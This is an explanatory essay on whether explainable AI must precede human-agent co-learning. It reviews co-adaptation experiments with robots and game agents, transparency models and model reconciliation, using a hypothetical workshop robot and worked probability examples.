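# Explainable AI in human-agent co-learning and the black-box problem in collaborative systems

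## Co-learning, black boxes and the claim that explanation must come first

Co-learning is the process in which a person and an artificial agent who share a task adapt to each other, keep the results and reuse them in later situations. An agent here is an AI system that chooses its own actions in the shared task, such as a robot, a game partner or a language-model assistant. Most research so far has taken place in laboratories, with simulated rescue missions, games and rehabilitation devices, but Hamouche et al. describe a larger project, AI4REALNET, in which AI systems and the human operators of electricity grids, railways and air traffic are supposed to learn from each other.

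Many agents learn their behaviour through training, and people often cannot tell from the trained agent why it made a decision. This is called the black-box problem. Explainable AI addresses it either by building agents whose decision steps people can follow or by explaining agents whose steps they can't. Many writers on human-agent teams argue that explanation must come before co-learning, because a person cannot adapt to a partner whose decisions are opaque, let alone correct it or learn from it. They may be right, but their argument combines several claims that need different evidence.

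In a hypothetical workshop, a person and a robot carry parts. The robot's trips down aisle 3 tend to go badly when a scanner there is running, and over some weeks of trial and error it has learned to avoid the aisle at those times. Nobody programmed that rule, and the robot gives no sign of it. The person sees only that the robot sometimes takes the short route down aisle 3 and sometimes goes round by aisle 4, although aisle 3 looks clear. The person might decide that the robot is faulty, or might start meeting it at the far end of aisle 4 and never wonder why it goes that way.

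### What counts as co-learning

Suppose the person does start waiting at aisle 4, and the robot in turn learns to hand its parts over there. This is already co-adaptation, which *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* defines as a process in which at least two parties concurrently change their behaviour, mental models or both, in response to changes in the task or team, while they collaborate. Neither party has to notice the change. It becomes co-learning only if both partners resume the arrangement on Monday, and again when they work in another room.

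People used "co-adaptation" and "co-learning" interchangeably for years. *Becoming Team Members* (van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx, 2021) makes the clearest attempt to separate them, using timespan, persistence and intention. Co-adaptation takes seconds to hours, and its results need not last and probably do not carry over to other contexts. Co-learning takes hours to weeks, and its results persist, possibly across contexts. The paper reserves "co-evolution" for slow change over weeks to years, which may never settle. It also requires that learning be an explicit goal of co-learning, so two partners who drift into a good habit and keep it for months would not qualify.

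*Design and Effects of Co-Learning in Human-AI Teams* (van den Bosch, van Zoelen and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same research group, takes a broader view. It distinguishes emergent learning, which arises from whatever happens during the work and sometimes without awareness, from intentional learning, which arises in situations designed to bring it about. The group's tool for intentional learning is the learning design pattern, a prepared sequence of interactions meant to make team members learn about the task or each other. It seems better to count both kinds as co-learning, because an experimenter can check whether partners keep and reuse what they picked up, but it is much harder to establish whether they were aiming to learn.

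One-sided training also differs from co-learning, because only one partner is supposed to adapt to the other. Examples are a robot tutor that adjusts its lessons to a pupil and an operator who learns the quirks of a machine that never changes. The distinction is easy to lose in practice. Even van den Bosch and colleagues, in their 2025 experiment with a simulated rescue robot, studied only what the people learned, which they described as a first step.

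### Where the idea came from

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the wish for partnership between people and computers to J.C.R. Licklider's 1960 paper "Man-Computer Symbiosis", which imagined close coupling between the two. Computers at the time could only work through problems that someone had fully formulated beforehand.

Experiments in which both sides adapt came four decades later. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024) dates the first to 2002, when Seiji Yamada and Tomohiro Yamaguchi had a person and an animated character play a game of mutual mind reading. The review covers English-language journal and conference papers from before January 2024, found by searching three databases. According to the grant record, KAKEN's *Mutual learning of mind mappings between a human and a lifelike agent*, each player had to learn the other's "mind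 mapping", roughly the link between what a player shows and the state of mind behind it. Yamada and Yamaguchi (2003), in *Mutual Adaptation between a Human and an Agent*, were already concerned with what happens when two parties adapt in parallel and what might interfere. The earliest study in the review was therefore about opacity, and its players had to guess each other's state of mind.

Progress was slow after that, at about one paper a year until 2017. The word "co-learning" arrived in 2015, by Kumar and colleagues' account, with a system in which people and AI worked on a colour-design task. Two papers from 2019 then gave the idea the shape it still has. van den Bosch, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2019), in *Six Challenges for Human-AI Co-learning*, held that machine agents need mental models of the task, of their own role and of other people's roles, and that they should be able to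 express and clarify their mental states to their partners. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Human-AI Co-Learning for Data-Driven AI*, set out three goals:

- mutual understanding, in which each side can anticipate the other, weaknesses included;
- mutual benefits, in which each makes up for what the other lacks;
- mutual growth, in which both go on revising their abilities.

Huang and colleagues complained that most work concentrated on getting machines to explain themselves. In their view, the AI must learn to explain its decisions, but people have as much to learn about expressing their intentions to a machine and teaching it. They announced studies but reported no results.

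The review by Kumar and colleagues shows how limited the research was by 2024. Their search found 373 papers, of which they kept 77 after excluding duplicates and some related work, such as studies of motor adaptation and of making art with AI. Of these, 26 used the term mutual adaptation, 19 co-adaptation, 17 co-learning, 13 mutual learning and 9 co-evolution, with some overlap. About half the studies had few or no participants: 15 had fewer than ten and another 23 reported none. The review's percentages need some caution because the base varies between 77 and 82 papers. The conclusion names "the black box issue of AI" among the challenges for future research, but the review did not find that opaque agents made worse partners, so it gives little support to the claim that opacity holds co-learning back. Kumar and colleagues recorded each study's task domain, type of agent, adaptation style,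 cognitive theories and sample size, but not whether the agent explained anything, and their main table lists explainable AI as a framework for only two of the 77 papers.

### Policies, black boxes and mental models

A policy is the rule by which an agent turns what it observes into an action. It is usually written π(a | o), the probability that the agent takes action *a* when it observes *o*. For the robot, *o* would include its position, its load and what its sensors detect of the scanner, and *a* might be "turn into aisle 3" or "go on to aisle 4". A programmer could write such a rule by hand, but in a learned model the rule contains a great many adjustable numbers that are set by training. After each trial, the training procedure adjusts them slightly to make actions that worked well more probable. When training ends, the robot rarely turns into aisle 3 while the scanner is on. This tendency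 is spread across the numbers, and no line of the program refers to scanners.

This is why an engineer can look inside a black box and still understand little of it. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) points out that the hardware is well understood and nothing literally prevents anyone from looking inside, but developers who use machine learning have only limited influence over how the system solves its problem. A system can also be opaque because its owner keeps its workings secret. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) takes this distinction between proprietary and overly complex systems from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, and adds that opacity comes in degrees and depends on who is looking. A plot of the robot's sensor weights might help its developer but would not help the person carrying the parts.

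That person works instead from a mental model, a picture of what the agent knows, wants, can do and will do next. The picture may be wrong ("it hates narrow aisles") and still be useful for a while. An explanation is an attempt to improve it. A policy is interpretable by design if people can read its decision steps, as they can with a small decision tree. Otherwise, a separate method has to produce a post hoc explanation after training. The faithfulness of that explanation is the degree to which it reports what really determined the decision. One approach, model reconciliation, starts from the person's model of the task and corrects it only where it differs from the agent's. Here the person would only need to be told that the scanner is running.

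So far, this discussion has covered only the AI's opacity to the person, but the person is also opaque to the AI. The robot can detect that the person has stopped in aisle 2, but it cannot observe whether they are tired, waiting for a part or puzzled by the last detour. Wenskovitch and North (2020), in *Interactive Artificial Intelligence*, call this the "two black boxes" problem and propose a symmetric model in which person and AI learn cooperatively and each phase of communication has its own difficulties. *What should I say?* (2024), however, suggests that the AI may have the easier job, since people reveal information through tone of voice, posture and facial expression, and a machine has none of these. I would hesitate to rely on that advantage until agents can use these signals reliably. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*,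 note that language models succeed on tests of reasoning about other minds, but that their performance shifts with the wording of the task, and that an agent can produce a plausible account of someone's intentions without keeping a consistent model of them.

Co-learning requires AI systems that can both adapt and explain themselves. In *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence*, Akata, Balliet and colleagues (2020) point out a further difficulty with this combination. They want AI systems that can explain their motivations and actions, an ability they regard as essential to human collaboration, but they also want systems that adapt, and the more a system adapts, the harder it is to trace why it made a given decision at a given moment.

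### What a teammate needs to offer

Engineers who build human-robot teams have more modest requirements than explanation. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) ask for three properties. Observability means that a partner makes the relevant parts of its status, and of its knowledge of the team, task and environment, visible to others. Predictability means that its actions are regular enough for others to rely on when they plan their own. Directability means that partners can direct each other's behaviour. All three apply to the person as well as to the robot, and designers aim to provide enough of each for the task, since too much information can do as much harm as too little.

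Observability, directability and predictability don't strictly require the robot to give reasons. A lamp showing its next turn would make it more observable, and a button that sends it down aisle 3 regardless would make it more directable. Reasons start to matter for predictability. A person who has watched twenty detours may predict the twenty-first, but be wrong because the person scanning has left for lunch and the robot goes down aisle 3. Johnson and colleagues cite a field study of scientists who worked with a robot in a desert and repeatedly had questions about why it had made certain decisions. They treat this as a problem of predictability, which seems right, because people often ask "why?" to find out what will happen next time. An explanation can help them predict that, but practice or a simpler robot might also help.

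### Three things "precondition" could mean

The strict claim is that there is no co-learning without explanation. A single human-agent pair would refute it if they adapted to each other with no explanation on either side, then kept and reused the result. People and agents can certainly adapt without explanations, so the strict claim depends on whether any of those adaptations last.

Some definitions of co-learning make the strict claim true regardless of evidence. Van Zoelen and colleagues divide co-learning into two alternating stages, co-adaptation and then communication about the adaptations, and Huang and colleagues include the AI's duty to explain in their definition. Co-learning then requires explanation only because it is defined to include it. If co-learning is instead defined by what partners keep and reuse, whether it requires explanation is an empirical question. Van Zoelen and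 colleagues also remark that human teammates *become* predictable and explainable by exploring and learning together, which counts against putting explanation first. On that view, understanding is partly a product of co-learning, so a team that waited for it before starting would delay the process that helps produce it.

A weaker claim is that partners co-learn less, or more slowly, without explanation. A single counterexample can't settle this claim, so testing it requires comparing similar teams with and without explanations. Both groups should get the same outcome feedback, meaning that the person is told the right answer or result after each case, because people may learn much of what an explanation would teach them from results alone. The choice of measure also matters, because a person may come to understand the agent better while the pair shows no human-AI synergy, meaning that it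 performs no better than the better partner would alone. Mirsky and colleagues want researchers to measure change in both partners and to check whether the person keeps their knowledge and skill after the assistance stops. They also observe that explanations do not consistently improve joint performance. The effect of explanation on learning could therefore be small, or in some settings negative, if explanations take up people's attention or lead them to trust the agent more than they should.

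The remaining possibility is that only some kinds of co-learning need explanation, most likely those that involve deliberate teaching. Suppose the owners move the scanner to aisle 4 and the robot, whose policy depends on where the scanner is, now goes down aisle 3 all day. A person who had merely got used to the detours would be waiting at the end of aisle 4 and would have to start learning again, but someone who knew the scanner caused them would change places the same morning and could explain the reason to a new colleague. Patient watching might eventually reveal that reason if the scanner has a visible warning light, but without one the person could watch for a month and not work it out.

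Even so, the missing reason may not have to come as an explanation from the robot. A supervisor could mention the scanner. Demonstration is also a form of teaching, and Mirsky and colleagues list it among the choices a good teacher has to make, along with asking questions and leaving the learner to practise alone. The robot could in principle drive up to aisle 3 with the scanner on, turn away, wait for the scanner to stop and then drive through, repeating this until the person understood.

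## Finding out whether opacity is what holds a team back

A team with an opaque agent may be failing for reasons other than opacity. If the agent is bad at its job, for instance, an explanation only takes up the person's time. Before adding explanations, a team builder should know what damage opacity does and how well teams have managed without them.

### How opacity misleads a willing partner

To adapt to an agent, a person has to predict what it will do next. Someone who can't see its reasons has to rely on its past behaviour, and a new user hasn't seen much of that. *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) describes a pilot study with a simulated maze in which two players each fetch a treasure, and one has to stand on a button to open a door for the other. The agent, which had learned from recordings of human pairs, finished the game with only 25% of participants.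 Its developers had earlier reported success rates of 85–100%, but with just four people, who played repeatedly and had probably got used to its behaviour. The two tests are too different for a close comparison, but practice seems to provide some of the benefit that people expect from explanations.

Practice can also teach the wrong lesson, because different rules often produce the same behaviour. Suppose the person in the workshop is considering two rules for the robot's detours:

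- A: it avoids aisle 3 every afternoon.
- B: it avoids aisle 3 only when the scanner runs.

Rule B is the true one. The scanner runs on 80% of afternoons, and the person knows that figure but never notices when it is on. They start with even odds on the two rules and then see a detour on five afternoons in a row. Rule A makes such a run certain, while rule B gives it a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. By Bayes' rule,

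P(A | five detours) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.33) ≈ 0.75.

The person has reasoned correctly but now thinks the wrong rule is three times as likely as the right one, rule B. This isn't rare, since one person in three would see the same five detours under rule B. The person also puts the probability of a sixth detour at about 0.95, when it is actually 0.80.

Watching for longer eventually helps. If rule A allows no exceptions, the first direct trip down aisle 3 refutes it, and under rule B that trip comes after five afternoons on average. But the person may think that a robot following rule A would still go directly down aisle 3 on 2% of afternoons. In that case, rule A still has a probability of about 0.22 after five detours and one direct trip.

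A warning light on the scanner would have prevented the mistake. It wouldn't have explained the detours, but it would have shown the person the one fact that distinguishes the two rules. The person would have seen that the light was on during all five detours. Both rules predict a detour in that case, so the odds would have stayed even, and the person would have known to watch for an afternoon with the light off.

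Without the light, the person now waits at the end of aisle 4. On the next afternoon with the scanner off, the robot comes out of aisle 3 and nobody is there. The person's rule is wrong, but from aisle 4 the robot seems to have malfunctioned. In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) collected people's accounts of a similar disagreement. Each participant had to work with a robot to turn a table and get the table out of a room. The robot tried to end up facing the door, where its forward sensor could see the exit, but it gave no reason. When the robot never gave way, 20% of participants had a poor opinion of its behaviour, and some blamed bad design. Others thought it couldn't move backwards, although some guessed that it was trying to face the door. People who decide that a robot is broken have little reason to keep looking for the rule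 it follows.

The example has also ignored that the robot changes during co-learning. If its training continues, five detours may come from five slightly different policies, and old observations become less informative. Suppose the person gives each observation a fifth less weight for every day that passes. The weights 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on add up to 5, so even an endless run of daily detours would count for no more than five fresh ones, and confidence in rule A would never rise above 0.75. Evidence for the true rule would fade just as quickly. An opaque agent makes this worse because the person can't tell when it has changed, and so doesn't know how much to discount old observations.

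### Adapting without being told why

People and agents can adapt to each other without explanations, and the table experiment shows one way. Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa based their robot on the Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model, in which a "mode" is a whole way of doing the task, such as turning the table clockwise. When the person's mode differs from the robot's, the model assumes that the person switches to the robot's mode with probability α and otherwise keeps their own. This probability measures the person's adaptability, from 0 for someone who never switches to 1 for someone who switches at once. The memory is "bounded" because the person judges the robot's mode from only the last few steps, three in the main experiment.

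The robot can't observe α, so it has to infer it, just as the person in the workshop has to infer the robot's rule. It starts by treating five values (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) as equally likely, which gives an average of 0.5. If the person has seen the robot's direction and still turns the other way, the robot multiplies the probability of each value by 1 − α and rescales. The average drops to 0.25 after one refusal and about 0.17 after a second, ignoring the model's small allowance for random moves. The robot weighs this estimate against the value of each way of finishing, and keeps pushing for the better one while the person seems likely to follow. Otherwise, it gives way.

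The experiment took place online, with 69 people who clicked buttons and watched video clips of the robot. All of them initially preferred the worse position. With the mutually adapting robot, 57% switched to the better one, compared with 26% with a robot that had swapped roles with them to learn their preference. Participants also rated the adapting robot as more trustworthy than one that never gave way. The length of the memory mattered too. In a pilot with a one-step memory, the person and robot kept switching past each other in 23% of cases, like two pedestrians in a narrow street. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports that mutual adaptation also beat one-way adaptation by the robot in social navigation and in shared autonomy, where a robot helps with a goal the user is steering towards.

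These people changed their behaviour, but it is less clear that they learned anything about the robot. In a follow-up with 43 people and repeated trials, the researchers expected reluctant participants to trust the robot more over time and then adapt more, but the results did not support this. In another follow-up, with 58 people, those who had not adapted at the table were also less likely to adapt when they met the robot in a hallway. A general willingness to give way seems to have carried over from one task to the other.

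In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017) later let the robot speak and tried the table task with 151 people. When the robot said nothing, 60% adapted. When it could say "I think I know the best way of doing the task", 79% adapted, which was not a significant improvement, and several participants doubted that the statement was true. When it could tell people which way to turn the table, all of them adapted, and they trusted it about as much as others trusted the silent robot. The robot's statement left out both the sensor and the door, so this isn't a fair test of explanation. It does show that people will change their behaviour for a partner that gives no reasons, although someone who has only followed an instruction may turn the table the wrong way again next time.

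In these studies the robot revised its estimate of the person but learned no new way of doing the task, whereas Van Zoelen and colleagues used a robot that learned during the work. In their simulated rescue, a person and a robot cleared rocks from an earthquake victim. The robot could lift or break large rocks, while the person could move only small ones but was better at foreseeing which rocks would fall. The robot used reinforcement learning to choose among three prepared strategies, trying them and keeping track of the rewards. Nobody explained the strategies to the 21 participants, but 13 adapted to them anyway. Six learned that the robot would often act if they stopped and waited, and seven discovered that they could steer it by standing on the rocks they wanted it to lift or break. The other eight showed no adaptation.

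The robot came to use its lifting and breaking strategies earlier with the seven participants who steered than with the others, so both sides appear to have adapted. The researchers did not test that difference statistically, and the robot's choices never clearly settled. Of the 23 interaction patterns they catalogued, five were stable arrangements, such as alternating between working and waiting, and 18 were sudden adaptations, such as copying the partner or trying to signal to it through actions.

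After five runs, people in the experiment also moved to a harder level, where they could try to reuse what they had learned, but the old strategies often failed. Their ratings of how fluently the team worked fell, then rose again over the last two runs. Van Zoelen and colleagues think partners need to communicate about their adaptations for these to survive such changes. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because none of the teams could communicate in this way. Their study of a robot on a leash, *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors*, is even weaker evidence. Eighteen people rated the collaboration as more fluent over four rounds, with the leash as their only channel of communication, but a human operator was steering the robot by fixed rules, so there was no learned policy to understand.

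The best case for lasting adaptation without explanation comes from *Real-World Human-Robot Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (Shafti, Tjomsland and colleagues, 2020). A robot arm held a tray with a ball, two barriers and a hole. A person controlled the tray's tilt along one axis and a learning agent controlled it along the other, so neither could get the ball into the hole alone. The agent gained 10 points when the ball reached the hole and lost one point for each step before that. In a pilot, ten people each trained an agent from scratch, then played with a human expert in its place. Five did about as well with the agent as with the expert, and five did worse with the agent.

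Seven newcomers then took part in the main study. The researchers briefly explained how reinforcement learning works, but not what the agent had learned. After 80 training trials, they froze the agents and had each person play with their own agent, then with four agents that other people had trained, and then with their own again, without saying which was which. Three people did consistently well with their own agent when it returned. The same three did significantly worse with one of the unfamiliar agents, so general skill doesn't fully explain their success. They had kept something specific to their own agent and reused it after 40 trials with others. The other four did less well, and three of them did better with that same unfamiliar agent than with the one they had trained.

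If co-learning only requires keeping a habit through an interruption, these three pairs refute the strict claim that it also requires explanation. But they learned a motor skill, and none of these experiments shows a habit lasting until another day or carrying over well to a new situation. Someone who thinks co-learning requires that kind of persistence can still defend the claim. People do learn lasting skills from game engines that explain nothing, but the engines don't adapt to them.

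### When good agents make bad partners

Two older results seem to support the opposite conclusion. Overcooked is a video game in which cooks share a kitchen and have to coordinate to deliver dishes. In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues found that agents trained with copies of themselves did very well with those copies but coordinated badly with people. A large part of the trouble arises before any person joins the game, so it can't all be due to people failing to understand the agents.

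In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of agents, starting from different random seeds, to play a version of Overcooked with three recipes, each of which needs an ingredient from both cooks. The agents succeeded in every game with the partner they had trained with, but in only 18.75% of games with unfamiliar ones. They often failed even when the new partner had settled on the same recipe, because each pair had developed habits that worked only between the two of them. No people took part, so human difficulty in reading machines can't explain the failures.

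Biswas and colleagues dealt with this by changing the training. They began with hand-written cooks that never adapt, then trained a second group of agents to work with them. Those agents learned to wait and see which recipe their partner was making. The researchers then froze this second group and trained the final agent with it. Because its partners tended to wait, the final agent learned to go first. In simulated games, it committed to a recipe before its partner about 80% of the time, which let the partner see early what it was making.

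This agent also worked better with people than PACE did, an earlier agent designed to adapt to its partner. Twenty-five participants played two rounds with each agent, with five short games per round. They delivered the dish in 79.6% of games with the new agent and 52.0% with PACE. Results improved during a round with the new agent but stayed flat with PACE. Neither agent explained anything. The study doesn't separate the person's adaptation from the agent's, and five short games are too few to show lasting learning.

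Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, improved Overcooked agents in another way. During training, they rewarded actions that made a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely, and then steered the agent towards the patterns of high-scoring teams. In their study of 30 people, one person paired with the new agent averaged 251.4 in a kitchen where ingredients had to pass along a chain, compared with 217.0 and 173.7 for pairings with two other agents trained on a wide variety of partners. Teams of two people and the new agent also beat teams with either alternative in one kitchen, but had no statistically reliable lead in the other layouts. Carroll's result therefore describes agents trained by one method and is a poor guide to what agents can now do. Better training has fixed much of what might have looked like an explanation problem. Explaining the old agents' habits might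 have helped too, but testing that would take experiments that add explanations to the game.

A complaint about an agent is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that opacity is hurting the team's work. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and have to work out what their partners mean by a limited number of hints. In 2021, Ho Chit Siu and colleagues had people play it with a learned agent and with one that followed hand-written rules. The scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred the rule-based partner. Its hints may have been easier to interpret, which would make opacity a cause of people's dislike of the learned agent, but the two agents also differed in other ways. Even with the newer Overcooked agents, Sheng and Paleja's participants still trusted machine teammates less than human ones.

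### A procedure for finding the cause

The checks below are a proposal rather than an established protocol. They start with prediction because opacity should harm it first. *Partner familiarity enhances performance in a manual precision task* similarly suggests that pairs of people who repeat a physical task together can learn to predict each other's actions and may coordinate better as a result.

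Before each of the agent's choices, ask the person what it will do next, and compare the answer with what it does. The choice of test cases matters a great deal. In the workshop, anyone who always answers "detour" will be right on 80% of ordinary afternoons, which looks like a decent understanding of the robot. The tester should therefore switch the scanner off for half of the trials:

| What the person knows | Correct on ordinary afternoons | Correct with the scanner off half the time |
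|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 80% | 50% |
| Rule B, but not whether the scanner is on | 80% | 50% |
| Rule B, and whether the scanner is on | 100% | 100% |

As the middle row shows, a person who has learned the true rule predicts no better than before if they still can't see the scanner. In that case the team needs the warning light as well as the explanation, or even instead of it.

Asking people for predictions might itself make them think harder about the agent. Van Zoelen and colleagues had a similar worry about thinking aloud, so they asked only some of their participants to do it. Rated fluency did not differ significantly between the two groups, but they did not measure prediction, so it would be sensible not to ask some participants for predictions.

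If the person predicts the agent's actions well and the team still does badly, opacity is probably not the obstacle. Poor predictions are harder to interpret, because an incompetent agent can be unpredictable too. The next step is to measure what the agent can do without the person. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Takes the Lead?* with four language models in a small maze. Three solved nearly every maze alone, while the fourth, Command R, solved 22%. Each model then shared a maze with a person and decided at every turn whether to move its own piece or have the person move theirs. The three capable models began by involving the person about 80% of the time when the person had the shorter route, and almost never otherwise. Command R gave the person 60–65% of the moves, more or less regardless of who was closer.

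Command R might have seemed the most cooperative of the four models to an observer who saw only how often each one turned to its partner. The four people in the experiment also co-wrote the paper, so it provides little evidence of how ordinary users would respond, but the case for measuring solo skill first doesn't depend on that.

If a task can't be done alone, like the tilting tray, the tester can pair the agent with someone who knows its policy well, such as its developer. If that pair succeeds where ordinary users fail, the agent is capable enough, and the users probably lack either the developer's knowledge or practice.

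Overload can also look like opacity. A workload questionnaire won't separate them, because working with a confusing partner is also tiring. Biswas and colleagues' participants, for example, felt less rushed with the new agent than with PACE (4.92 against 6.64 on a seven-point scale), although the timing was the same for both. A better test is to keep the agent as it is and pause the task before each prediction. Someone who predicts well during a pause but not at full speed understands the agent but lacks the time to use that understanding, so a longer explanation during the work would add to the overload.

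The task may also hardly need cooperation. If the person and the robot can each carry their own parts to a shelf, it doesn't matter which aisle the robot takes, and the person may be right to ignore it. A team can check this by having the two work separately for a while and comparing the output with what they produced together. If it stays the same, understanding the robot better will help little.

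If opacity is still the likely cause after all this, the next test is to tell half of the users the reason for the agent's behaviour and give the other half the same amount of time to practise. In the workshop, both groups should be able to see the scanner's light, so that they differ only in whether they have been told what it means for the robot. If the informed group predicts the robot better and the team's work also improves, opacity was holding the team back. If only the predictions improve, the main obstacle is somewhere else.

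## Deciding what the agent should explain

Once a team knows that opacity is holding it back, someone has to choose what the agent will explain. The robot in the workshop could report its destination, its next turn, the state of the scanner or the kinds of parts it tends to drop. It shouldn't report everything. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) point out that a needless explanation can mislead, because people who hear an explanation of something they already understand may start to doubt their understanding.

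### What each kind of information is good for

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues published a well-known scheme called the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model. They started from Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is going on, understands what it means and projects what will happen next. Following the same division, an agent should show its partner what it is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. On an afternoon with the scanner running, the robot's display might read "Taking gearbox to bench 2 by aisle 4", "Scanner running in aisle 3" and "Arriving in about 60 seconds".

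That checklist is useful, but a designer with room for only one line of text still has to choose from it. The current goal or subtask is usually easy to report, and knowing it helps the two partners avoid duplicating work. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* recommends displaying intentions at every level of the goal hierarchy, because operators who can't see them have trouble predicting what the system will do next. Different people also need different levels. Someone waiting at bench 2 wants to know that the gearbox is coming, while someone standing in aisle 4 wants to know that the robot is approaching. Neither message explains the robot's detour, because both routes serve the same goal.

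The robot's predicted next action is the most useful thing for the person to know for the next half minute, and the person can soon check whether the prediction was right. But the prediction is out of date as soon as the robot has acted, so the robot has to announce every action. A person who has relied on these announcements may be no better at predicting what the robot will do when the display fails.

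An agent's beliefs and reasons take longer to read than its actions, but they can apply to situations that haven't come up yet. They also expose mistakes. If the display shows that the scanner is running and the person can see that it is unplugged, they have found a faulty sensor, which a message like "turning into aisle 4" would hardly have revealed.

If the agent reports its confidence, the person can better decide which cases to check. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) treats confidence, like explanations, as an extra feature of the task that people can take into account. But the reported confidence has to match the agent's actual success rate, and even an accurate "60% sure" doesn't show what might be wrong.

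A known weakness is more general than a confidence score, and a person can learn it before the work starts. Suppose the robot also identifies parts with a camera. It gets 90% of dry parts right but only 40% of oily ones, and a fifth of the parts are oily. The person gets 75% right in both cases. Overall, the robot is right 80% of the time:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80

A person who knows only that figure should always accept the robot's answer, so the pair will also score 80%. If the person knows about the oil, they can overrule the robot on oily parts, and the pair will score

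0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.87,

which is better than either partner alone. The gain comes entirely from the person being better than the robot at oily parts. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* similarly expects guidance of this kind to help most when people and AI are good at different cases. If the developers don't know the weaknesses, they can look for them by training a small decision tree to predict the agent's past mistakes.

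This option has experimental support. In *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) studied AI-based decision support for operators of a system that keeps changing while they work, and found that explaining the AI's weaknesses improved performance. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), the AI explained its individual recommendations instead. It was about as accurate as the participants, and on three datasets its help raised their accuracy above what either achieved alone, but the explanations did not add to that gain. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but a designer who has data on where the agent fails should probably try telling people about those failures before building anything more elaborate.

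### Choosing the reason by what the person has wrong

Reasons are harder to select than the other kinds of content because there are so many of them. The detour depends on the scanner, but also on the layout of the building, the robot's speed and the location of bench 2. In model reconciliation, the agent corrects only the person's mistaken beliefs, and only those they need corrected to see why the plan makes sense. This fits a finding in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* that experts most often requested an explanation when the agent's choice differed from their own first decision.

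Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, introduced the method for planners, which are programs that search for the lowest-cost sequence of actions that reaches a goal. They criticized earlier planners for justifying a plan by their own model of the task, even when the listener had a different one. A model here is a list of statements about the starting situation, the goal and the available actions, including each action's requirements, effects and cost.

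Call the agent's model M_R, the person's model M_H and the agent's best plan π*. An explanation E is a set of corrections that each bring M_H closer to M_R. Chakraborti and colleagues call E complete if

C(π*, M_H + E) = C*(M_H + E).

The left side is the cost of the agent's plan in the person's corrected model, and the right side is the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. If they are equal, the person has no reason to prefer another plan. A plan that can't reach the goal has infinite cost. A minimal explanation is the smallest E that satisfies this condition. Listing every difference between the models gives a complete explanation, but a single correction may also be enough.

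In the workshop, suppose that the scanner now has a warning light, so the person can see that it is running. The person's model differs from the robot's in four ways:

- The person doesn't know that a running scanner blocks aisle 3.
- The person thinks a gate closes off aisle 5, but the owners have removed it.
- The person thinks aisle 5 would take 50 seconds if it were open, but floor repairs have raised that to 90.
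- The person thinks the robot's battery is full, but it is half empty.

The robot goes by aisle 4, which takes 60 seconds. The person expects it to take aisle 3, which would take 40.

| What the robot tells the person | Aisle 3 | Aisle 4 | Aisle 5 | Best route in the person's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 s | 60 s | closed | Aisle 3 |
| Scanner rule | blocked | 60 s | closed | Aisle 4 |
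| Scanner rule and gate | blocked | 60 s | 50 s | Aisle 5 |
| Scanner rule and repairs | blocked | 60 s | closed | Aisle 4 |
| All four corrections | blocked | 60 s | 90 s | Aisle 4 |

The minimal explanation is one fact, "a running scanner blocks aisle 3". The robot doesn't need to mention the battery. Chakraborti and colleagues also consider a simpler method that corrects only the person's mistakes about the actions in the plan. It would fail here because the person is right about aisle 4, and their mistake is about aisle 3, which the robot avoids.

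The third row shows how a later fact can undo an explanation. If the person hears about the scanner today and a colleague mentions the missing gate tomorrow, the detour looks foolish again, although both statements are true. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further correction can undo it. In the workshop, the smallest monotonic explanation has two parts, the scanner rule and the repairs. Partners who work together for months will keep learning, so co-learning seems to need monotonic explanations, even though they are longer.

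To find a minimal explanation, the program starts from the person's model and tries one correction at a time, then pairs, and so on. After each attempt it finds the best plan in the corrected model, and it stops when that plan is no better than the agent's. The search for a monotonic explanation starts from the agent's model and works towards the person's, looking for the largest set of differences that can safely be left out. Both searches can be slow, since ten differences allow 1,024 combinations. In one block-stacking problem, the search for a minimal explanation took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten. Minimal explanations needed one to three of the ten differences in the block-stacking and planetary-rover problems, but four or five of the five in a delivery problem.

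A follow-up with the same main title, by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), tested the idea on people in a mock search-and-rescue mission. In one study, 22 participants had to justify a route to a teammate with an outdated map. Those told only to show that the route was correct and optimal mostly listed every difference between the maps, but those also told to be brief mostly produced minimal explanations. Many were not fully sure that map corrections were enough, and some added comparisons with routes the teammate might have expected. In the other study, 27 participants judged whether a robot's route was the best available and could give up a few points for an explanation. Those who did usually judged correctly. This is good evidence that people can use such corrections, at least when the only disagreement is about a map. The participants didn't have to remember anything for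 a later mission, so the studies provide little evidence about learning.

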